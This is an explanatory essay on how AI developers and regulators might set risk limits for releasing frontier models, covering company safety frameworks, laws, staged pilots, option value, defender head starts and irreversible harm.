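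The result depends heavily on each attacker's chance of success without the model. If that chance were 0.001%, a model could double it and only just reach the limit of 1 in 10,000. Two developers with the same limit could therefore set very different capability thresholds if they disagree about this baseline.

### What companies and laws require

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published. None expressed the risk the company would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

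OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to setting a fixed limit on severity. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and at "Critical" capability it requires safeguards during development as well. But the framework sets no maximum probability for that harm. The worked example's catastrophe would qualify as severe, but these definitions don't determine whether a 0.1% chance of it is acceptable.

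In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time and concluded that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already begun to revise the rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. It covers abilities such as helping people with a basic science degree to make chemical or biological weapons. For models with such abilities, Anthropic recommends that any leading developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This standard limits the marginal probability of a catastrophe but doesn't give a number. Anthropic promises specific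 protections of its own and expects to meet the standard, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also requires the company to explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is the kind of trade-off a fixed limit is supposed to prevent. An earlier version was closer to a fixed limit because it allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped this rule in February 2026, mainly because it thought one company's restraint might achieve little if others went ahead.

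Both companies use a fixed past baseline for some thresholds. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests the AI models of 2023 as a baseline for novel weapons. The worked example compares a release with today's world, so its ceilings become easier to meet as rival models improve. A fixed baseline avoids this, although other clauses in the policies respond to what rivals release.

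In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework used "Critical Capability Levels". According to Stelling and colleagues, it associated these levels with a heightened risk of severe harm but defined neither the risk nor the harm.

The laws leave much of the job of setting a limit to the companies. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework with criteria for acceptable risk. They must define levels of risk by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

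New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to a fixed limit on risk. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that made it more like California's law, and it was set to take effect in January 2027.

| Framework or law | Size of harm | Probability limit | Main test |
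|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Described in words | None | Capability thresholds and a "strong argument" for safety |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | High and Critical capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Undefined | None | Critical Capability Levels |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | None | Risk levels that the developer defines by capability |
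| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | None | The developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (bill of June 2025) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None | "Unreasonable risk" |

So none of the six has a number to compare with the 0.1% in the worked example. A company's published risk estimates may not include one either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, describes various dangers from misaligned models in its section headings as "low", "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

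### Where fixed limits give strange answers

Even with perfect estimates, a fixed limit on risk can lead to choices that are hard to defend. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) makes this case against frequency-fatality lines, showing that they can conflict with expected utility.

Suppose a regulator requires that the yearly chance of N or more deaths stay at or below 100/N. This allows a 10% chance of at least 1,000 deaths, a 1% chance of at least 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of at least 100,000. Model A has a 9% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, a 0.9% chance of causing 10,000 and a 0.09% chance of causing 100,000. It stays just within all three limits and would kill 270 people a year on average. Model B has a 0.11% chance of causing 100,000 deaths and no other risk. The regulator must reject it because it exceeds the limit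 for 100,000 deaths, although it would kill only 110 people a year on average.

A moderate dislike of large disasters doesn't justify this. Even if an accident with N deaths is weighted by N^1.5, so that one with 100,000 deaths is 1,000 times as bad as one with 1,000, model A is still worse. The regulator rejects B because the test depends only on the point where a curve comes closest to the line or crosses it, not on how much risk lies elsewhere.

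Simple probability limits can also give developers a reason to gamble. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 2,000. Opening the API would exceed it, so the developer's best permitted option is trusted access, worth $1.9 billion. But the developer could draw lots, with a four-ninths chance of opening the API and a five-ninths chance of trusted access. The overall chance of catastrophe would then be exactly 1 in 2,000, and the expected value would be about $5.1 billion. Someone who maximises expected utility never gains by drawing lots, because a lottery between two options can't have a higher expected utility than the better option.

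A regulator can forbid this by applying the limit after the draw. But uncertainty about a model is often much like a draw that has already happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is of a dangerous kind, which carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and that otherwise it carries no risk. The overall risk is 0.1%, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. If a test then reveals that the model is the dangerous kind, the risk rises to 1% and exceeds the limit. The developer should clearly respond to that result. A plan to keep the model open whatever the test shows would meet the limit today, but with a 10% chance of exceeding it later. It is harder to decide whether a regulator should approve such a plan in advance.

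CVaR has the same flaw as the worst-10% average discussed earlier, so analysts can disagree even about the size of the risk. An analyst who rolls back the tree gets a 99% CVaR of $1 trillion, because the dangerous branch has that value and is likely enough to fill the worst 1% of cases at the start. An analyst who looks at the whole tree at once gets $100 billion. With a ceiling of $200 billion, the first analyst would reject the release and the second would approve it.

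The gap can be far larger than tenfold. If a catastrophe requires three events in a row, each with a 1% chance, its probability is one in a million and the CVaR of the whole tree is $100 million, but rollback still gives $1 trillion. Breaking an attack down into more steps is normally good practice, but with rollback it could make a tiny risk look like a certain disaster.

Expected harm and the probability of catastrophe don't have this problem. Expected harm, for example, is $10 billion in the dangerous branch, and 10% of that is $1 billion, the same as for the whole tree. A regulator who wants developers to use decision trees should therefore put the ceiling on one of those two measures or specify that CVaR applies to the whole tree.

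All these ceilings also fail to limit a developer's total risk if they apply to one release at a time, because the developer can make many releases that each pass. A regulator could instead set a yearly total for each developer. Koessler and colleagues describe a combined limit for US rocket launches, though it combines several dangers from one launch rather than the risk from several launches. To simplify licensing, the industry replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which left the total about the same.

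### Why someone might still want a limit

Defenders of limits can accept most of this and reply that expected utility is better only when the analyst is honest. A company that wants to publish its weights can adjust several numbers in an expected value calculation to justify doing so. In the worked example, claiming an extra $5 billion in research benefits would make the expected value of open weights equal to that of the API, and research is the benefit that outsiders can check least easily. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000, the same claim would not affect the decision, so an auditor could ignore the benefits and concentrate on the risk estimate.

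That estimate is still hard to audit, and Koessler and colleagues think a regulator might have to produce its own. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which the argument for a system's safety becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Their remedy is to gather evidence about risk throughout development, instead of assembling a justification just before release. A numerical ceiling could easily make the problem worse if a developer could meet it just by writing down a smaller number.

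A limit can also work as a commitment. If a company sets its limit before it sees the risk estimate, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. This is a strong argument for limits set by a government, but a weaker one for limits companies set for themselves. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A company can also be stricter than its written policy. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

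The law gives developers a small incentive to follow their own frameworks. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one. A numerical limit would make violations easier to identify, which may be one reason companies don't publish any. The fine is also small compared with the $4 billion that the company in the earlier example expected to earn from its API.

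The hardest problem for defenders of a fixed limit is that it gives a company a stronger reason to produce a low risk estimate. Suppose the API's true risk is 0.3% and the company reports 0.1%. Without a limit, the error raises the API's calculated expected value from $7 billion to $9 billion, but the API is the best choice either way. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000, the same error would allow a release that should be prohibited.

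Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors, each of whom judges one step of an attack. This makes it harder for any one person to aim for a particular total, but it doesn't help if they all err in the same direction. If five assessors each underestimated the probability of their step by 20%, their combined estimate would be about a third of the true risk, so a true risk of 0.3% would be reported as just under 0.1%.

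A margin of safety offers some protection, and Koessler and colleagues think it should be larger when the harm is severe and irreversible. A regulator could require the top of the estimated range, rather than the middle, to be below the limit. If the API's estimated risk ranged from 0.03% to 0.3%, the API would then fail a limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). Trusted access would pass even if its true risk were ten times the estimate.

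## Testing first and releasing in stages

In the comparisons so far, the developer makes a single release decision using what it already knows. A developer can often learn more before deciding by running a limited trial. The new model in the earlier example has a 10% chance of being a dangerous kind. If it is, releasing it on a public API carries a 1% risk of catastrophe; otherwise it is safe, so the overall risk is 0.1%.

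The developer can open the API immediately or run a pilot first. The pilot catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. It causes no harm itself, but the delay cuts the year's benefit from $10 billion to $8 billion. If the pilot raises an alarm, the developer withdraws the model and gets no benefit.

### Rolling back the two-stage tree

For a developer that goes by expected value, rollback starts with the choices after the pilot.

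1. After an alarm, the model is certainly dangerous. Releasing it would be worth 8 − 10 = −2, so the developer withdraws it, which is worth 0.
2. Without an alarm, the model may still be dangerous, because the pilot misses 2 dangerous models for every 90 safe ones it passes. The chance that the model is dangerous has fallen from 10% to 2.2%, and the chance of a catastrophe to 0.022%. Releasing it is worth 8 − 0.22 = 7.78, so the developer releases it.
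3. The pilot has an 8% chance of raising an alarm, so it is worth 0.92 × 7.78 + 0.08 × 0 = 7.16.
4. Immediate release is worth 9, so the developer skips the pilot.

A developer with a risk tolerance (R) of 250 follows the same steps using certainty equivalents. Releasing the model after a quiet pilot is worth 8 − 250 ln(1 + 0.000217 × (e⁴ − 1)) = 5.10. Running the pilot gives a 92% chance of 5.10 and an 8% chance of 0, which is worth 4.69. Immediate release is worth −3.05, so this developer runs the pilot.

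| Option | Expected value | R = 500 | R = 250 | R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the API immediately | 9 | 6.82 | −3.05 | −17.5 |
| Pilot first | 7.16 | 6.72 | 4.69 | 1.56 |
| Trusted access | 1.9 | 1.68 | 0.66 | −0.93 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pilot is better than immediate release when R is below about 486. Without it, a developer with R = 250 would choose trusted access and one with R = 200 would withhold the model. If they ran the pilot first, both would open the API in 92 cases out of 100.

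The pilot also helps under a fixed limit, because it cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.02%. The API would then meet a limit of 1 in 5,000, but still not one of 1 in 10,000.

### What the pilot's information is worth

The *value of information* is the most a decision-maker would pay to learn something before choosing. Under expected value or exponential utility, it equals the value of the best plan with a free test minus the value of the best plan without the test. The table treats the pilot as free, so the benefit stays at 10 if the release goes ahead.

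| | Expected value | R = 500 | R = 250 | R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan without the test | 9 | 6.82 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Best plan with a free test | 9 | 8.56 | 6.53 | 3.39 |
| Value of information | 0 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The test is worth nothing to the risk-neutral developer, even though it catches most dangerous models. On the API, a dangerous model brings a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 10, so withdrawing it gains nothing on average. Information has value only when it could lead to a better choice. (If the developer could fall back on trusted access after an alarm, the test would be worth slightly more, but never more than an extra 0.16.)

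The actual pilot reduces the payoff by 2 whenever the release goes ahead, or by 1.84 on average. At R = 500 that is slightly more than the information is worth, which is why the two plans are so close in value. As the developer becomes more cautious, the value of the information rises and then falls. It falls because a developer with R = 200 worries a great deal about the dangerous models that the pilot misses.

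A developer can use the same tree to see which assumptions change the decision. If a dangerous model had more than a 3.3% chance of leading to catastrophe, even a risk-neutral developer would run the pilot. At R = 500, the pilot would beat immediate release if it caught about 85% of dangerous models instead of 80%. False alarms have little effect on a cautious developer's choice. At R = 250, the pilot would have to stop about 56% of safe models before trusted access became the better choice.

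The assumption that the pilot is harmless matters much more. At R = 250, a pilot with a 0.03% chance of causing a catastrophe would be no better than trusted access, even though that chance is less than a third of the risk of opening the API. A developer can make a pilot safer by admitting fewer and better-known users, but those users are also less likely to try what an attacker would.

### Option value

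Waiting can be valuable even to a decision-maker who isn't risk-averse, if an early choice is hard to undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* both showed this in 1974. In the standard example, someone can develop a piece of land now or later but can't restore it afterward.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a two-period version. Suppose (with invented figures) that in the second period a dam has a 60% chance of being worth $40 million more than the valley it would flood, and a 40% chance of being worth $50 million less. Its average advantage is $4 million. An analyst who used only that average would build immediately if the dam made any profit in the first period.

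But a planner who waits will learn which case is true and build only in the good one, for an average gain of 0.6 × $40 million = $24 million. The extra $20 million is the *option value* of leaving the valley alone for now. Building immediately makes sense only if the first period's profit is larger than that. In general,

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. It can never be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before.

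The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this quantity "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It differs from an older idea that economists call "option value", which depends on risk aversion and can be negative. In finance, a firm that can postpone an investment holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a set price. Fisher shows that this approach is mathematically equivalent to quasi-option value. In both, delay has value only if the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it.

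Option value and the value of information are closely related but can differ. If the dam would make $10 million in the first period, the best plan without learning is to build immediately, which earns $14 million on average. With learning, the best plan earns $24 million on average, so the information is worth $10 million, while the option value is still $20 million. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proves that the value of information bounds option value, and warns that some of these results change when a planner can develop part of the land.

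Staged releases are partial in this way, so the general advice to wait should be applied with some care. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the advice holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Waiting also preserves less option value for a hosted model than for open weights, because the developer can usually switch a hosted model off.

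### Learning by waiting or by using

Delaying a release is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime, and economists disagree about how that learning happens. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes a model in which people learn simply because time passes. A new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous misuses, and some industries that have adopted it can't switch back if a disaster happens. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

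In a simplified form of their rule, an industry should adopt the new technology when

N − O > μλη [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the industry's yearly output with the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The bracket is the loss if all that happens, which equals the old output the industry gives up plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces. δ is the damage as a multiple of the new output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

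In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries that had adopted the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would range from one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the last industry should adopt after about 40 years, but if the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

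A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities, so being stuck with it would do more harm. When the growth rate is close to the discount rate, a short delay also sacrifices little compared with the enormous gains to come. But in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

These long delays depend partly on the starting point. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old and new technologies are equally good in year 0, so switching gains almost nothing at first. Their formula implies that no industry should adopt the slower-growing technology until about year 18, or the faster-growing one until about year 9. If the slower-growing technology were already 50% more productive than the old one in year 0, about 12% of industries should adopt it immediately. Many users of AI would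 say that it already gives them a gain that large.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and often reaches the opposite recommendation. In this model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Full use for one period is certain to reveal any harm. If people can then stop using the technology, an early rollout has the extra benefit of showing them whether to continue.

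Suppose that using a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Without any learning, people should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. At a 35% chance, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But there is a 65% chance that the technology proves safe and brings 1 in the second period. If people value next period's benefits at 90% of this period's, that prospect is worth 0.585 today, so adoption gains 0.185 overall. With these figures, adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm.

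The general condition is μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where μ is the chance of harm, b the benefit, d the damage and δ now the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expression for total benefit gives a plus.)

When people can't reverse adoption, how much they should adopt at first depends on how likely they think harm is at the start. With the same figures and a 20% chance of harm, they should adopt fully if they can't learn more about the risk, but only about 69% if they can. With a 26% chance, they shouldn't adopt at all if they can't learn, but should adopt about 47% if they can, to find out more. Gans gives the general pattern in a table that compares first-period adoption with what would be best if nobody could learn.

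| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory or with time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Catastrophic misuse fits neither model very well. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, a year without one on a public API lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.9%. The pilot in the example lowers it to 2.2%. Wide use quickly reveals common harms such as fraud, but for a rare attack, a developer has to look for earlier signs, such as blocked requests or users trying to get past the safeguards. It can find some of these signs only after release and others through its own tests.

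The quiet-year problem also weakens Gans's case for speed, because the first clear evidence of danger may be the catastrophe itself, and withdrawing the model would not undo it. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might help people learn or increase the danger, and that their model includes neither effect.

### When a regulator controls the trial

Both models leave out disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) suppose that a developer is more optimistic than society and that the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs. In the first period, the developer can release its model to everyone or to a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information, but each extra user adds to the harm to others. In the second period, the developer can expand the release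 or withdraw it.

The best size for a trial depends on the ratio of the expected future gain from the information to the immediate net harm of adding a user. The developer's ratio is too high because the developer ignores most of the harm to others and expects less harm in the first place. In one version of the formula, a developer with a ratio twice as high as the regulator's would want a trial four times as large.

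Economists often recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a company for the harm it causes to others. A tax equal to the actual damage works if the developer and the regulator agree about the danger, because the developer then has the same reasons to be careful as society does. But a developer that sees less danger than the regulator does will expect to pay too little. In the worked example, a developer that believed the API's chance of catastrophe was 0.01% instead of 0.1% would expect a yearly bill of $0.1 billion instead of $1 billion.

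The regulator could instead charge developers in advance for the expected damage, using its own estimate. But the right tax would be higher for a more optimistic developer, so developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. With a single rate per user, the regulator can make trials the right size on average, but some will still be too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule solves the problem. The regulator allows full release if expected benefits exceed expected harm. Otherwise it allows only a trial, capped at the number of users it thinks best. After seeing the results, it approves a wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. They assume every developer is at least as optimistic as society, so each runs the largest trial allowed, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

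A tax at a constant rate per user fails in the first period, but a tax can work perfectly well in the second, when the regulator charges nothing if the model is good for society and takes all the revenue if it isn't. Even in the first period, a tax that took all of a developer's revenue for running a trial of the wrong size would have the same effect as the rule, because in practice it would be a limit on users.

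The two-stage rule also works when limited liability caps what a company can lose, because a limit on users applies regardless of how much the developer can pay. The weakness is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too worried, the rule will make trials too small, and a developer with better information cannot correct the error.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that holding companies liable for harm after it occurs works better in many cases than restricting them in advance. In the model, two technologies compete, people learn about harm by using them, and everyone starts with the same estimate of the danger. Liability lets companies act on new information without waiting for a regulator, but it works less well if they believe they will never have to pay.

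| Model | How people learn | Beliefs about harm | Can adoption be reversed? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes | Shared | Not always | Adopt gradually |
| Gans, on the rate of adoption | Use | Shared | Compares both cases | Adopt fast if reversible and the chance of harm is not too high |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Limited trial or full release | Developer is more optimistic, and its beliefs are hidden | Yes | Limit the trial, then approve or withdraw |

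These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. A developer that can learn from red-team tests has little reason to hurry, while one that needs to see real misuse attempts has to give some users access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for the second approach in an interview, saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro and colleagues, who quote the interview, would partly agree, but they would have the regulator decide how much to ship.

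Their rule resembles financial regulators' *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms test a product on a limited number of customers. Britain introduced these in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. The researchers recall that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that an AI company would limit a release to learn about its dangers. They now cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example.

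### Giving defenders a head start

In the two-stage tree, a pilot shows how dangerous a model is but does not change the danger. With cyberattacks, a delay can also reduce the danger, because defenders can use the new model to repair software before attackers get access to it. Landolt and colleagues study this with a game in which the lab decides when each side gets the model and each round lasts a week.

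The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and send out a patch, which about 11% of machines install each week. The attacker can also study a published patch to work out what it repairs. Each side attempts one step a week and is more likely to succeed with a better model. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, for example, raises the attacker's weekly chance of completing an exploit from 14% to 26% and the defender's weekly chance of completing a patch from 24% to 31%.

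The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success. The times below are rough calculations from their estimates for a single flaw, and they leave out the attacker's shortcut through published patches.

| Who has the new model | Attacker's time to an exploit | Defender's time to a published patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
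| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but the attacker gains more because it has fewer steps to complete. If only the defender has access, it finishes first by a week and a half on average. That lead doesn't remove the danger, because it takes about nine weeks for all machines to install the patch.

With two flaws in the game, the best policy for Mythos Preview is to give only defenders access for 24 weeks. This reduces the attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27, about the same as if both sides still had GPT-4o, a much weaker model from 2024. The defender's losses fall by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from exploiting a completely unpatched flaw for a week. The lab loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, so the net gain is about 2.3.

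The success rates come from a panel of simulated experts. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five roles, including a malware specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. They gave each one the same evidence, including test results on attack and defence, data on how quickly attackers exploit published patches, and the developers' own reports. Each simulated expert then estimated the chance of success at every step for five AI models. The method is a version of the Delphi technique, in which researchers collect and combine a panel's judgements.

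To check how much the uncertainty matters, the researchers ran the game 150 times for each step from one model to the next. In each run, they drew every success rate at random from a bell curve with the average and spread of the panel's answers. Defender-only access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the pair of models, and in 95% for Mythos Preview.

That is good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact success rates. But one AI model played all five roles using the same evidence, so the answers may well share its mistakes, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than their spread. Every run also used the same game structure, including the defender's longer sequence of steps, which drives the result.

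The case for 24 weeks is much weaker than the case for some head start. In the random runs, which used one flaw instead of two, the median for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks. A large software company has far more than two flaws to repair. The length also depends on the lab's cost of delay, which the researchers had no public data to estimate. They chose a value from the range in which the best delay is neither zero nor the maximum. They say the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

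Other simplifications affect the result in different directions. The defender can see the attacker's exact progress, which no real defender can, and the attacker cares only about causing damage, which probably makes attacks too frequent. All defenders act as one, so the game leaves out what happens to a small organisation that the lab excludes from the early-access group. There is only one lab, and no attacker obtains the new model early. If a rival published a similar model after six weeks, most of a 24-week head start would disappear.

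The result also applies only where defenders can use the model to repair weaknesses faster. A hospital can't install a software patch against a new disease, although early access might help researchers develop a vaccine or a test. A developer worried mainly about biological misuse would need a separate argument for delay.

Finally, the game measures the benefit of a head start in units of software damage, not dollars. In the worked example, offering trusted access for 24 weeks before opening the public API would give up about $3.7 billion of benefit. To decide whether the delay was worthwhile, a developer would need a dollar estimate of the damage it would prevent.

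## When the harm or the release cannot be undone

A pilot or a head start is useful because the developer can still change its plans afterwards. It can lose that freedom in three ways. The release itself may be permanent, because nobody can recall published weights. The harm may also be permanent, as it is when people die. Finally, a large enough disaster could leave no one able to learn from the mistake and choose better next time. These don't always occur together. For example, a developer can switch off a hosted model that helped someone kill 100,000 people, but the deaths remain. Published weights can't be recalled even if nobody ever misuses them.

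### How permanence changes the numbers

Suppose a developer opens the public API and withdraws it after three months. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 0.025%, and the risk from new use then ends. Open weights carry a 1% risk in the first year and, if nothing changes, in every later year. Over ten years that comes to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

The worked example covers only one year, in which open weights bring a benefit of $14 billion and an expected loss of $10 billion. If both continued unchanged, every later year would also be worth $4 billion, and permanence would cost nothing. But suppose the benefit halves each year as better models appear, while the danger stays the same because attackers prefer an old model that nobody can monitor. The benefits over ten years then come to $28 billion and the expected loss to about $96 billion. A release that looked good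 over one year loses $68 billion over ten. (If the danger also halves each year, the release still gains about $8 billion.)

Permanence also matters if the risk rises after release. If someone discovers a technique that raises the yearly risk to 3%, open weights lose an average of $16 billion a year from then on, even counting their full benefit. A host could shut the model down, but a developer who publishes the weights gives up that option value.

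In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain why safeguards and licences are poor substitutes for a recall. Even users who adapt a model for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken its safety training. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. The Chinese military has reportedly used Meta's open models, although Meta's licence forbade it. Özcan and colleagues also warn against waiting for clear evidence of harm, because it may come too late to affect the decision.

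Permanent harm makes the loss larger. If a catastrophe reduces income by $50 billion a year forever, the present value of the loss is $50 billion divided by the analyst's discount rate, or $1 trillion at 5%, $5 trillion at 1% and $10 trillion at 0.5%. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the API is still the best choice at a 1% discount rate, but at 0.5% its expected value falls to zero and trusted access is better. So two analysts who agree on every probability can disagree about the release because they use different discount rates.

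If a disaster ended civilisation, the loss would include everything people would otherwise have done. World income of $114 trillion a year, discounted at 2%, has a present value of $5,700 trillion. The API's $10 billion benefit would then justify at most about a 1 in 570,000 chance of such a disaster, compared with a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Even this estimate of the loss leaves out whatever life is worth to people beyond their income.

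### Small risks over many releases

If each release has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a hundred releases have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one. Approving releases one at a time can therefore lead to a series whose combined risk is too high.

A series of releases can be bad even though each release looks good on its own, if a second epidemic would arrive before hospitals had recovered from the first, or if society could not recover from one of the catastrophes. Expected value does not show this, because it adds up the releases, so a hundred API releases worth $9 billion each are worth $900 billion together. Exponential utility does not show it either, because the certainty equivalents of independent releases also add up. Both calculations use the same $1 trillion cost for each catastrophe, however many came before it.

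Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes this point about human extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the largest chance of extinction they would accept from continued AI development, and gave 2% as his own. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% over a hundred releases, each could add only about 0.02%. If 0.02% were the limit for catastrophe in the worked example, trusted access would meet it but the API would not.

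### The ruin argument

Some writers think irreversible losses need their own rule. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, start from a gambler who loses everything and so cannot return to the game. Someone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. They conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

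They also measure harm by both how much it destroys and how long it lasts. Permanent destruction then counts as an infinite loss, which is still infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so no benefit can balance it. They would forbid an action with a suspected risk of ruin unless scientists were nearly certain it was safe, and would require those proposing it to prove its safety.

The ban covers only irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. Taleb and colleagues would put severe limits on genetically modified crops but consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. By the same test, a model that helped someone start an epidemic might come under the ban, while one that helped someone break into a company's network probably would not.

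The claim that ruin is inevitable depends on people taking the risk forever and on the risk not shrinking towards zero. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per exposure, the chance of ruin reaches 50% after about 6,900 exposures. If the risk starts at 0.1% and better safeguards halve it with each release, the total risk stays below 0.2% however many releases there are.

Treating the harm as infinite also makes it impossible to compare two dangerous options. Withholding a model still leaves some chance of ruin, perhaps from a rival's model or from a natural epidemic that the withheld model would have helped to stop. If both options have infinite expected harm, the calculation cannot favour one of them even if its risk is a million times smaller. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That may justify ignoring the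 risk from a natural epidemic, but not the risk from a rival's model.

Many economists would say that expected utility already accounts for ruin if the analyst models the whole series correctly. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of increasing a player's wealth by 60% or halving it. The expected gain is 5% a round, so a risk-neutral player keeps accepting. After 20 rounds, average wealth across players is 2.65 times the starting amount, but a player with ten wins and ten losses has only 11% of it left. A few very lucky players raise the average. A player whose utility is the logarithm of wealth refuses the first round, because a win adds 0.47 to utility and a loss subtracts 0.69.

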